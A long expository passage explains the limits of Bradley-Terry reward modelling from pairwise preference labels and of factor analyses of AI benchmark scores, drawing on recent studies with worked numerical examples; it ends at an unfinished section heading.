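A Bradley-Terry model can fit preference labels exactly even when nobody has compared the responses. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that the labels fit such a model whenever the winning and losing responses to each prompt are drawn independently. Suppose a developer takes every winner from a strong model and every loser from a weak one, without comparing them. If a certain answer makes up 30 per cent of the strong model's responses and 10 per cent of the weak one's, its fitted reward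 is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10, plus an arbitrary constant.

### What Bradley-Terry training learns from mixed reasons

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context", such as the rater's identity or the objective they judged by. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average win rate against the others.

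In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof that the best-fitting rewards rank responses in the same order as their actual average win rates. At the best fit, no small change to any reward improves the predictions, and this happens only when each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Raising a response's reward always raises its predicted average win rate, so the two orders must match. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

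Adding a third answer, C, shows what this does to the 60–40 split. C is more badly wrong than B and less tidy, but tidier than A. The 60 per cent who judge by accuracy rank the answers A, B, C, and the 40 per cent who judge by tidiness rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
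| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Bradley-Terry training puts B first, although most people prefer A to B. The fitted rewards predict that A will beat B about 42 per cent of the time, but it wins 60 per cent. Without C in the data, A would have come first. Some developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority verdict before fitting, and Halpern and colleagues point out that this ranks responses by how many pairwise contests they win. This would also put A first. The choice between these two rules decides whether the right answer or the tidy one gets the higher reward, though it can look like a detail of data cleaning.

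Win rates also omit how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and asks them whether they want to hear about a grant for low-income families. Suppose 80 per cent of its users have high incomes and lose 1 point of utility from reading about the grant, while the other 20 per cent gain 20 points. Including the information raises average utility by 3.2 points. If the low-income students gained only 2 points, including it would lower the average by 0.4. The labels are the same in both cases, with 80 per cent against the information. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from any number of such comparisons. Bradley-Terry training does recover it when hidden context adds the same sort of random noise to every response.

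Their experiment used preference data from Anthropic. Raters had judged about half of the comparisons by helpfulness and honesty and the rest by harmlessness. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both halves, without marking which objective the raters had used for each comparison. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

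| Labels used for training | Jailbreaks where the model scored the harmful answer higher | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model had learned something between the two objectives, and in a quarter of the tests helpfulness won where it should have lost.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained models that predict a range of utilities for each response instead of one number. From these ranges they calculated r², the share of the variation in utility that the responses account for, with hidden context responsible for the rest. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the mixture. The lower value for the mixture indicates that hidden context affected the labels, but not what that context was. The value is also hard to interpret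 without the separate halves for comparison, because a second version of the method gave 0.53 for the harmlessness labels alone, the same as the first version gave for the mixture.

The ranges were useful even without names for the objectives. When the researchers scored each response by the bottom 1 per cent of its range, a response that some raters would hate could no longer win because of a high average score. In the second version, this cut the jailbreak rate from 32.1 to 13.4 per cent, while agreement on helpfulness stayed at 66.2 per cent.

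### Raters who may answer "incomparable"

When raters must choose between two options, their answers don't show whether they felt torn. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) therefore allow four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. They ask how much of a rater's separate objectives can be identified from these answers.

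In their model, the rater gives each option a utility on each objective. Take the differences between the two options, one per objective. Let S be the sum of these differences and D their spread, calculated by subtracting their mean from each, squaring the results, adding them up and taking the square root. Each answer then has a score:

first is better: S ÷ 2

second is better: −S ÷ 2

equally good: α

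incomparable: γ × D + β

The probability of an answer is e^(its score) divided by the sum of e^(score) over all four answers. The constants α and β set how readily the rater calls options equal or incomparable, and γ sets how strongly conflict between objectives affects the probabilities. With one objective and only the first two answers, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

The main theorem assumes that utilities are weighted sums of known features of the options, that the comparisons are varied enough, and that the number of objectives is known. Unlimited answers then identify the total utility of every option. They do not fully identify the utilities on the separate objectives, because the probabilities depend on the differences only through S and D.

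With two objectives, little ambiguity is left. If the differences sum to 4 and each lies 1 away from the mean, they are either (3, 1) or (1, 3). Across all the data, this leaves open only which objective is which. The scale is also ambiguous. Doubling γ and halving every gap between the objectives changes no probability, so (3, 1) could just as well be (2.5, 1.5). Drago and colleagues resolve this by fixing γ in advance.

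With three objectives, choices reveal much less about the reasons behind them. Suppose the differences in accuracy, format and length are (3, 0, 0). Their sum is 3 and their mean is 1, so the deviations are 2, −1 and −1, and D = √6. If the differences are instead (−1, 2, 2), the deviations are −2, 1 and 1, and the sum and D are unchanged. With α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, a rater in either case answers "first" 46 per cent of the time, "second" 2 per cent, "equal" 17 per cent and "incomparable" 35 per cent. Yet the first option is far more accurate in the first case, while in the second it is less accurate but better on format and length.

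Infinitely many other triples fit too, including (2, 2, −1). If the three differences are a point's coordinates, all points with the same sum lie on a plane, and those that also have the same spread form a circle on it. Turning every pair's point around its circle by the same angle gives a new set of utilities that predicts exactly the same answers. A half turn replaces each of an option's utilities with twice their average minus the original, which changes (3, 0, 0) into (−1, 2, 2). Mirror images work as well. Decomposed Reward Models avoid this ambiguity only by requiring their directions to be perpendicular and ordered by variance.

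Drago and colleagues prove that the learned utilities and the true ones give the same best policies for the equally weighted sum. The missing information therefore matters for diagnosing faults or changing the weights, but not for maximising that sum.

The theorem holds for this model, but real raters may behave differently. Someone who sees that one option is more accurate and no worse on anything else has no conflict to resolve, so a 35 per cent chance of "incomparable" seems far too high for (3, 0, 0). The model allows it because D measures how unequal the differences are, but not whether they point in opposite directions. If people answered "incomparable" more often for (−1, 2, 2) than for (3, 0, 0), their answers would distinguish the two cases. Drago and colleagues conjecture that four answers can identify only a limited number of objectives, but they have not proved this for every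 model. Their illustration uses a simulated grid world, so how people use the fourth answer remains to be tested.

### Reward, attention and defaults

The models so far assume that raters notice what they care about. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, drops this assumption and writes the log odds of choosing one response over another as

log odds = default + attention × reward gap

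The reward gap is the difference a careful judge would find after considering everything relevant. Attention measures how much of that difference gets through to the choice. The default covers influences such as the order of the responses or a familiar format. The 60 per cent win rate now has many more explanations, three of which are:

| Default | Attention | Reward gap | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
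| 0 | 1 | 0.405 | A is slightly better, and raters noticed |
| 0 | 0.1 | 4.05 | A is far better, but raters mostly missed it |
| 1.405 | 1 | −1 | A is worse, but its format won people over |

More generally, Xing proves that for any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the comparison data exactly. Even if every default is set to zero, any rewards that rank each compared pair as the majority did will still fit the data, given suitable levels of attention. We can't tell which of these explanations is right by using a larger reward model or collecting more labels of the same kind.

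The second row is the worrying one for AI developers. Raters may split nearly evenly between a sound response and one with a subtle but dangerous error, and a Bradley-Terry model would then give the two nearly equal scores.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose A beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time, while B beats C 88 per cent of the time because the difference is easy to see. The majority prefers the better option in every pair. But Bradley-Terry training ranks options by their average win rate (the Borda result), so it puts B first, with 64 per cent to A's 60.

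Xing looked for such effects in real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models. If one score per model explained the votes, the log odds around any loop of models would add up to zero, apart from sampling noise. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, the part of the data that no set of scores could explain was 4.2 per cent, against about 2.5 per cent expected from noise alone (p = 0.008). The excess is small, and it weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. It also isn't specific to attention, since pooling voters with different objectives could produce it.

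Xing recommends measuring how people choose as well as what they choose. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so they knew how much closer one bar was each time. Xing calculated that a single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer and almost none about how much closer it was. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of that gap, with people averaging 2.2 seconds for ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest gaps. That is a modest amount, and it comes from a visual task. Time spent on a long written answer may be harder to interpret, but annotation platforms usually record response time already.

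The other remedy is to raise raters' attention, for example by giving them tools that help them find errors. In Xing's model, the information a label carries about the reward gap grows with the square of attention, so doubling attention helps about as much as collecting four times as many labels.

### Changing what people compare

Developers can also choose which responses raters compare. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025), Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat a pair of responses like a medical treatment and the rater's choice like its outcome. They ask when labels reveal what a rater would choose if only one attribute of a response changed.

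Raters' labels identify the difference in reward between any two responses to the same prompt if four conditions hold. The label on a pair of responses must be the choice the rater really makes when shown that pair. Whatever determines which pairs a rater sees must not also affect the choice. The analyst must have identified every attribute that influences the reward, and every combination of those attributes must have some chance of appearing.

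Everyday data collection often breaks the second condition, because people judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves. Doctors ask more specialised medical questions than other users and may also prefer more technical answers. A reward model trained on their choices could learn to give higher scores to medical answers that use jargon, whoever asked the question.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated a similar problem with an extended version of the Anthropic data, in which every pair had separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They gave the reward models the objective behind each label. When all the helpfulness labels came from ordinary requests and all the harmlessness labels from requests meant to provoke harmful answers, the models did well on new examples of the same kind. They scored just under 55 per cent, barely better than guessing, when tested for helpfulness on the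 provocative requests and harmlessness on the ordinary ones. Accuracy rose as the researchers mixed the two kinds of prompt, so recording the objective helps much more if people also judge each objective on a variety of prompts.

In another experiment, labels came from a known reward that weighted truthfulness at ¼ and instruction-following at ¾. The researchers varied the correlation between the two attributes in the training data (collinearity), then tested the models on new responses with the same correlation and on responses where the correlation was negative.

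| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

A developer who tested only on data like the training data would see a drop of less than two points and miss most of the damage. In the full source dataset, the correlation was 0.63.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend controlling the attributes of the responses that people compare. The simplest way is to use pairs that differ in only one attribute. In the 60–40 example, suppose 60 per cent of people judge only by accuracy, 40 per cent judge only by tidiness, and anyone who sees no difference on their own objective picks at random. When two answers differ only in accuracy, the accurate one wins 60 + 20 = 80 per cent of the time. When they differ only in tidiness, the tidy one wins 40 + 30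 = 70 per cent of the time. If everyone shared one additive reward instead, the log odds of those two results would have to differ by 0.405, the log odds of the original 60–40 split. An 80 per cent win rate for accuracy would then require 73 per cent for tidiness. Telling 70 from 73 per cent reliably would take several thousand labels on each kind of pair, but no number of labels on the original pair could distinguish the two explanations.

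These pairs would also help in the model of Drago and colleagues. If the developer knows that two options differ only in accuracy, the true differences in format and length must be zero. That excludes (−1, 2, 2) and all other rotations around the circle, and it also fixes the scale. The only remaining ambiguity is that format and length could be swapped, and a second pair that differs only in format would resolve it.

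The information depends on how well the developer built the pair. Complete answers tend to be long, so someone who shortens one to test length will often cut content too. Even in a well-built pair, raters may overlook the difference. They can see a messy layout at a glance but may need ten minutes to find an error in a proof, so a narrow win for the correct proof may mean only that most raters didn't look for the error.

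A developer can instead tell raters which objective to use and store that instruction with each label, as Anthropic did. In the 60–40 example, competent raters would all choose A if asked about accuracy and B if asked about tidiness. These labels show how the answers compare on each objective, but not how much each objective counted in the original choice, because the labels would be the same under either explanation of the 60 per cent. To learn that, the developer still needs overall choices, either on well-chosen pairs or repeatedly from the same people.

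### What people say they want and what they reward

Asking people how much each objective matters to them seems an easier way to learn the weights. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested how well these stated priorities match behaviour, using the PRISM dataset of conversations and ratings. In PRISM, 1,396 people first rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety. They then scored 29,347 responses from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100, usually seeing several responses to the same prompt.

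Response length, which the survey hadn't mentioned, had the strongest link to the scores. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.56 more points among responses to the same prompt, after adjusting for which model wrote each response and where it appeared on the screen. Lists and headings were associated with 1.93 more points, and refusal language with 2.14 fewer.

Whether stated priorities matched the scores depended on how the researchers measured each quality. They first used simple features of the text, such as the number of figures and capitalised words as a stand-in for factual content. People who said a quality mattered more to them did not reliably give more credit for its stand-in. The average effect was 0.08 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers instead measured each quality by how other participants had perceived the model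 that wrote the response, the average effect rose to 0.93. People who said they valued creativity, for example, tended to favour models that others found creative. Much of the mismatch in the first result therefore came from poor measures of the qualities, so that result is weak evidence that people don't know what they want.

The same caution applies to length. Participants also perceived longer responses as more factual and as covering more viewpoints, so the 5.56 points may reflect a preference for length itself or for information that takes more words to convey. These ratings can't show which. Comparing responses with the same content but different lengths would provide better evidence.

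People's requests for shorter or longer answers predicted how much weight they gave length in later conversations, but their priorities among the surveyed qualities did not. Those who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. The software used to find these requests caught only about a fifth of them, so the finding is based on the people who made their wishes most explicit.

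Even so, information about individuals hardly helped predict which response they would prefer. People differed consistently in how much weight they gave to length, but Chen and colleagues had about six conversations per person, so they could estimate those weights only roughly. Adding personal information raised accuracy on new conversations by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what everyone had in common raised it by 1.11.

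## Whether benchmark scores measure one ability or several

A table of benchmark results keeps the separate scores that a preference label loses. But separate scores for maths, coding and science do not necessarily measure three abilities. If every model that does well at maths does equally well at coding, the two benchmarks may measure the same ability, and averaging them loses little information.

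### One scale for many benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A plain average would be misleading, because most models have results on only some of the benchmarks, and 60 per cent on a hard test is a better result than 60 per cent on an easy one. The method, which Ho, Denain and colleagues describe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), gives each model a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. It then looks for the values that best reproduce the known scores:

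predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. The slope sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. This is the Bradley-Terry curve with a benchmark in place of the second response.

Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 1 and a hard one has a difficulty of 3, both with a slope of 1. A model that scores 73 per cent on the easy one and 27 per cent on the hard one has a capability of 2. Another model, tested only on the hard benchmark, scores 50 per cent, so its capability is 3 and it should score about 88 per cent on the easy one. The first model links the two benchmarks because it has results on both. With enough such links, Epoch AI can compare models released years apart, even when the newer ones get top scores on the older tests. The scale's zero point and unit are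 arbitrary.

The formula gives each model only one capability value. If a model scores 88 per cent on a coding benchmark and 50 per cent on a maths benchmark of the same difficulty and slope, the closest the formula can get is to predict 69 per cent on both, which is off by 19 points each time. Large errors like this across the table would be evidence against a single scale.

### What the general component leaves out

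Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the index predicts the actual scores very well. It also applies principal component analysis, which Luo and colleagues used on preference data, to the scores behind the index. The first component accounts for about half the variance. Its weights are all positive and fairly even, and the twelve largest range from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced maths problems. A model therefore scores high on this component by doing well on nearly all the benchmarks.

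The second component gives positive weights to benchmarks in which a model carries out long tasks on a computer, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35). It gives negative weights to two vision benchmarks, VideoMME (−0.35) and VPCT (−0.28), and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). The analyst first described the component as being good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and perhaps maths. A colleague said, "it's Claude". The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI. All ten date from 2025 or earlier, so the contrast may not hold for newer models.

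Epoch AI compared the size of each component with those in random tables of the same shape. The first component was far larger than chance would produce, the second was borderline, and the rest were consistent with noise. The other half of the variance is not necessarily all noise. If only one benchmark tested chess, a model's skill at chess would be unrelated to its other scores, and this method could not distinguish that skill from luck.

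The table also needed preparation, which could affect the result. Epoch AI kept benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. When a model had results at several reasoning settings, the analyst used the highest, and filled each gap with an average of the scores of the five most similar models, giving closer matches more weight. This assumes that models with similar results on the benchmarks they share will also have similar results on the others, so the completed table will not show a model's unusual strength in an area where it hasn't been tested.

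### Two histories behind one table

Epoch AI gives two explanations for the large first component. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve, but developers invest in all of them because customers want them all.

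Suppose a developer's three successive models score 40, 60 and 80 on both maths and coding. A single improvement may have raised both scores each time, or separate teams may have raised them by the same amount. The correlation is 1 in both cases, so nobody can tell from the scores alone which happened. The two explanations lead to different forecasts, however. Under the first, progress on today's benchmarks brings progress on tasks that nobody has tested, but under the second, someone has to work on each improvement separately.

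Epoch AI treats the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced maths. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data might be stronger evidence, though such training could carry over well to other tasks.

### Different abilities from the same correlations

Principal component analysis always produces a first component that captures as much variance as possible, which favours a general ability over several narrower ones. Factor analysis makes this choice easier to see. It explains each benchmark's scores as follows:

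score = loading 1 × factor 1 + loading 2 × factor 2 + a part specific to that benchmark

A loading measures how strongly a benchmark depends on a factor. If the factors are uncorrelated and all scores have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings on factor 1 plus the product of their loadings on factor 2.

If two coding benchmarks have loadings of (0.7, 0.5) on two factors and two maths benchmarks have loadings of (0.7, −0.5), the correlation between the coding benchmarks is 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74, and so is the correlation between the maths benchmarks. The correlation between a coding benchmark and a maths benchmark is 0.49 − 0.25 = 0.24. Factor 1 looks like general ability, and factor 2 looks like a contrast between coding and maths ability.

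An analyst can treat each pair of loadings as a point on a graph and turn the axes by 45 degrees. The new loadings are the sum and the difference of the old ones, each divided by √2:

| Benchmark | General ability | Contrast | Coding ability | Maths ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| Coding 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| Maths 1 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Maths 2 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.14 | 0.85 |

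There are now two nearly separate abilities and no general one, but the correlation is still 0.74 between the coding benchmarks (0.85² + 0.14²) and 0.24 between a coding and a maths benchmark (2 × 0.85 × 0.14). A model that scores 1 on general ability and 1 on the contrast scores 1.41 on coding ability and 0 on maths ability. It can be described either as a strong model that leans towards coding or as a strong coder that is average at maths, and testing more models would not help to choose between these descriptions.

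Rotating the axes also changes how dominant the largest factor appears. Before rotation, general ability accounts for 66 per cent of the variance that the factors explain, and the contrast accounts for 34 per cent. After rotation, coding and maths account for 50 per cent each. Whether one factor explains most of what benchmarks have in common therefore depends on the choice of axes as well as the data.

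Two other descriptions also reproduce the correlations of 0.74 and 0.24. If the abilities are allowed to correlate, each benchmark can have a loading of 0.86 on its own ability and none on the other, with a correlation of 0.32 between the abilities. A third description has a general ability on which every benchmark has a loading of 0.49, plus separate coding and maths abilities with loadings of 0.71. Descriptions that fit can therefore differ even in the number of abilities. Analysts usually choose between them by convention, for example by preferring factors on which each benchmark has either a large loading or almost none.

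### How the counting rule affects the answer

Most studies choose how many factors to keep using eigenvalues, which measure the variance along each component. Four uncorrelated benchmarks would have four eigenvalues of 1, whereas the four above have eigenvalues of 2.22, 1.26, 0.26 and 0.26. Under Kaiser's rule, an analyst keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, which means keeping two here.

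If the contrast is weaker, with loadings of 0.3 and −0.3, the eigenvalues are 2.38, 0.78, 0.42 and 0.42. Kaiser's rule now keeps only one factor, although two factors produced the correlations. Parallel analysis, the comparison with random data that Epoch AI used, would also keep only one. Testing more models would not make either rule keep the second factor, because as the number of models grows, the eigenvalues of random data approach 1 while the second eigenvalue of the real data approaches 0.78.

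The number of factors found in benchmark scores can depend as much on the rule used to count them as on the data. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied three rules to the scores of 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks. Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis both gave one factor. The second eigenvalue was 0.91, below the 1.57 that parallel analysis required for a second factor. The Bayesian information criterion, which weighs better fit against extra complexity, gave four factors.

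*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest count, eight factors, from tests of 60 language models on 44 tasks. It chose the number of factors by combining Kaiser's rule with a requirement that they explain 85 per cent of the variance. Two language models then named the factors based on the tasks with the highest loadings. The names include general language understanding, long-document comprehension, and graduate-level reasoning.

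Some of the eight factors are better supported than others. Nine tasks have loadings of at least 0.78 on general language understanding, but the highest loading on social and ethical judgement is 0.38, so that factor explains only 14 per cent of the variance in the task most closely related to it. A language model graded the 19 tasks that required written answers, and using the same judge for all of them could itself add correlations between their scores.

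Maimon and colleagues tested their choice of eight factors by also trying six, seven, nine and ten. With fewer factors, some skills merged or disappeared. Adding factors changed the original eight much less. They also left out 30 per cent of the models at random and recovered similar factors. But before comparing two solutions, they rotated one to match the other as closely as possible, so the test shows that the set of factors as a whole is stable, not that the eight named axes are the right ones. They acknowledge that the loadings are fixed only up to a rotation, and they do not claim that eight is the only correct number.

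The factors are useful for predicting task scores. Maimon and colleagues used them to estimate the results of 20 left-out models on all 44 tasks from each model's results on only 12 of those tasks, with an average squared error of 0.095 on standardised scores. But the plain average of task scores was better than the average of the eight skills at predicting Chatbot Arena ratings, with a rank correlation of about 0.86 across 13 models, compared with 0.73.

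### Whether the general factor is only size or progress

Models released years apart will rank in a similar order on almost any benchmark. Suppose two old models score (10, 20) and (20, 10) on maths and coding, and two new ones score (80, 90) and (90, 80). The correlation between maths and coding scores is −1 within each generation, because the model that is better at maths is worse at coding, but it is 0.96 across all four models.

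Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. Its summary gives a median of 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types, but its description of the analysis reverses these two figures. Epoch AI advises caution about its results because some of its benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025 while others cover only about a year, and a wide range of dates tends to raise correlations.

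Researchers can remove the trend over time by predicting each score from the model's release date and analysing what is left. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, did this for 19 models with results on five benchmarks. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent, and all ten correlations stayed positive, so a general component remains among models of the same age. This component could still reflect how models are developed rather than a single ability, because a developer with more money can improve everything at once. Removing the trend also removes real progress, so 77 per cent is not necessarily the more accurate figure.

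Krakauer also argues that the general component has weakened as models have become more specialised. On four benchmarks, it explained 79 per cent of the variation among 3 models from up to February 2023, 92 per cent among 8 models from the following year or so, 80 per cent among 7 models from mid-2024 and 64 per cent among 4 later models. This is very little evidence for a trend. In the earliest period, the first component had to explain at least half the variation, because two components always explain all the variation among three models. Krakauer calls the results provisional because the samples are small.

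After removing the first component from the five benchmarks, Krakauer found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. This average is weak evidence of specialisation, because the subtraction would produce it even if no model were specialised. The component weights all five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's remainders must add up to about zero. If the remainders also have equal variances, their average correlation has to be about −1/4. The positive correlations that remain between MATH and GPQA Diamond (0.59), and between GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53), are better evidence of groups of related abilities, though they also come from only 19 models.

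Model size could also explain why scores correlate. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) studied 4,395 models on 19 sets of reasoning problems from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. Subtracting the scores predicted from model size lowered the average correlation between problem sets from 0.64 to 0.48. Parallel analysis gave five factors before this adjustment and six after.

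Kearns then compared two ways of fitting five factors. An ordinary factor analysis produced a dominant factor with 72 per cent of the shared variance. In a model that let size influence the factors and also transformed the scores, the largest factor had 41 per cent. Kearns concluded that the dominant factor was a stand-in for size. But a version with the transformed scores and no information about size also gave 41 per cent, so including size can't explain the drop.

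The transformation corrects for guessing and stretches differences near the top of the scale. On a test with five answer options per question, moving from 90 to 95 per cent counts about three times as much as moving from 60 to 65. Even a technical choice like this can turn one dominant factor into two large ones.

Kearns also tested whether the factors could predict scores on a set of problems left out of the analysis. The model that included size had a lower error than principal components on 12 of the 19 sets. Its average error was 1.156, against 1.473 for principal components, but the difference was not statistically significant.

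*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers specify in advance which benchmarks may depend on which factors. This restricts rotation, but the restriction comes from the researchers' theory, not the data. The paper compared six theories using more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions on six benchmarks. The table gives each theory's error in fitting the correlations (lower is better). It also gives the probability that the theory assigns a higher chance of success to a right answer than to a wrong one, using answers left out of the fit.

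| Theory | Fitting error | Probability of ranking a right answer higher |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated abilities | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| One general ability that acts through six others | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated abilities | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| One general ability and six unrelated specific ones | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| One general ability and six correlated specific ones | 0.04 | 0.77 |

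Hardy and colleagues prefer the theory with one general ability and six unrelated specific ones, because it both fits the correlations and predicts well. The most flexible theory fits slightly better but predicts much worse, a common sign of overfitting. The evidence for the specific abilities is weaker than it looks in the table, because flexible theories could fit well even when the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the benchmarks' names describe real abilities.

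The general factor rose strongly and consistently with model size, while most of the specific factors barely changed. Ranking models by the general factor gave an order similar overall to the leaderboard's (rank correlation 0.86), but only one of the roughly 40 models in the leaderboard's top 1 per cent was also in the top 1 per cent of the new ranking.

The studies differ so much in their data and methods that their counts are hard to compare:

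| Study | Data | Method for choosing factors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 on, with gaps filled | Comparison with random data | One component and a borderline second |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 models, 44 tasks | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | Eight factors |
| Kearns | 4,395 models, 19 problem sets | Comparison with random data | Five factors |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 models, six benchmarks | Comparison of six theories | One general and six specific factors |
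| Krakauer | 19 models, five benchmarks | Kaiser's rule | One component |
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | Comparison with random data | One factor |

The number of models explains part of the difference even between studies that used the same rule. With 96 configurations and 12 benchmarks, the largest eigenvalue has to exceed 1.79 to beat random data. With 4,395 models and 19 problem sets, the threshold is only about 1.14, which lets much weaker factors pass. The choice of tasks also matters, because a factor can appear only if at least two or three tasks depend on it. The 19 sets in BIG-Bench Hard include detecting sarcasm, tracking shuffled objects and counting, while the 44 tasks in the study by Maimon and colleagues range from film reviews to legal reasoning.

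### When two tests of the same benchmarks disagree

Zhu ran a structural test and a predictive test on the same data and got different answers. The structural test counts factors by finding groups in the correlations. The predictive test measures whether several factors can forecast a model's score on a new benchmark better than a single average can.

The data came from a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, as it stood on 6 July 2026. It lists models at different reasoning settings as separate configurations, and 96 of these had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the twelve are "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work. GDPval covers professional tasks, Terminal-Bench v2.1 covers work at a computer's command line, and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking test agents that use tools to help customers. Zhu asked whether these four measure something that the others do not, and set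 thresholds before the analysis:

| Prediction | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | Over 50% of shared variance | 74.5%, met |
| That factor follows release date | R² of at least 0.30, and higher than for any other factor | 0.505, met |
| Removing the date trend weakens it | Share falls by at least 15 points | 14.9 points, not met |
| The economic benchmarks form their own factor | Parallel analysis keeps a factor on which all four have loadings of at least 0.40, higher than on any other factor | Only one factor kept, not met |
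| Several factors predict economic scores better than one average | The interval for the gain excludes zero, and most of the four benchmarks improve | Gain of 0.037 (0.019 to 0.055), met |

The third result missed its threshold by a tenth of a point, and its 95 per cent interval runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so we can hardly tell from the data whether the fall was large or small. The 15-point threshold was also based on a misunderstanding. Zhu had thought that adjusting for size caused the fall from 72 to 41 per cent in Kearns's study, and later corrected this without changing the threshold.

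For the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. One method used only the average of the eleven. The other used three factors, which Zhu recalculated each time without the configurations whose scores were being predicted. Across the four economic benchmarks, the average explained a mean of 77 per cent of the variance, and the three factors explained 81 per cent. The gain was clear for three of the benchmarks but uncertain for τ²-Bench. The mean gain was almost the same, at 3.8 percentage points, when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model.

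These figures come from ridge regression, a linear method that discourages large weights. With two methods based on decision trees, the three factors did worse than the average on all four benchmarks. The linear methods had lower errors, which is a good reason to prefer them, but the result still depends on a choice of method that the original plan left open. The evidence that the plan came first is also weaker than usual. According to file records, Zhu saved it 59 minutes before capturing the data, but deposited it publicly only afterwards.

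The structural and predictive results can both be correct, because an ability can be too weak to count as a factor and still improve predictions. In the four-benchmark example with the weaker contrast, neither Kaiser's rule nor parallel analysis would ever keep the second factor. Yet the average of the other three benchmarks explains 33 per cent of the variance in a coding score, while a regression that can give more weight to the other coding benchmark explains 38 per cent.

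The gain does not show that the economic benchmarks measure a distinct ability. The three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by 0.048 on average. Zhu predicted each economic benchmark with the other three still in the data, so the improvement may come from the similarity among those four. With three factors, the four economic benchmarks share a factor, but two other benchmarks have higher loadings on it than two of the economic ones: Terminal-Bench Hard, which Zhu had classed as scientific coding, and a test of general knowledge. Zhu concludes that a leaderboard should report separate scores alongside its index, because the average misses useful information about every benchmark.

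### Evidence that correlations cannot provide

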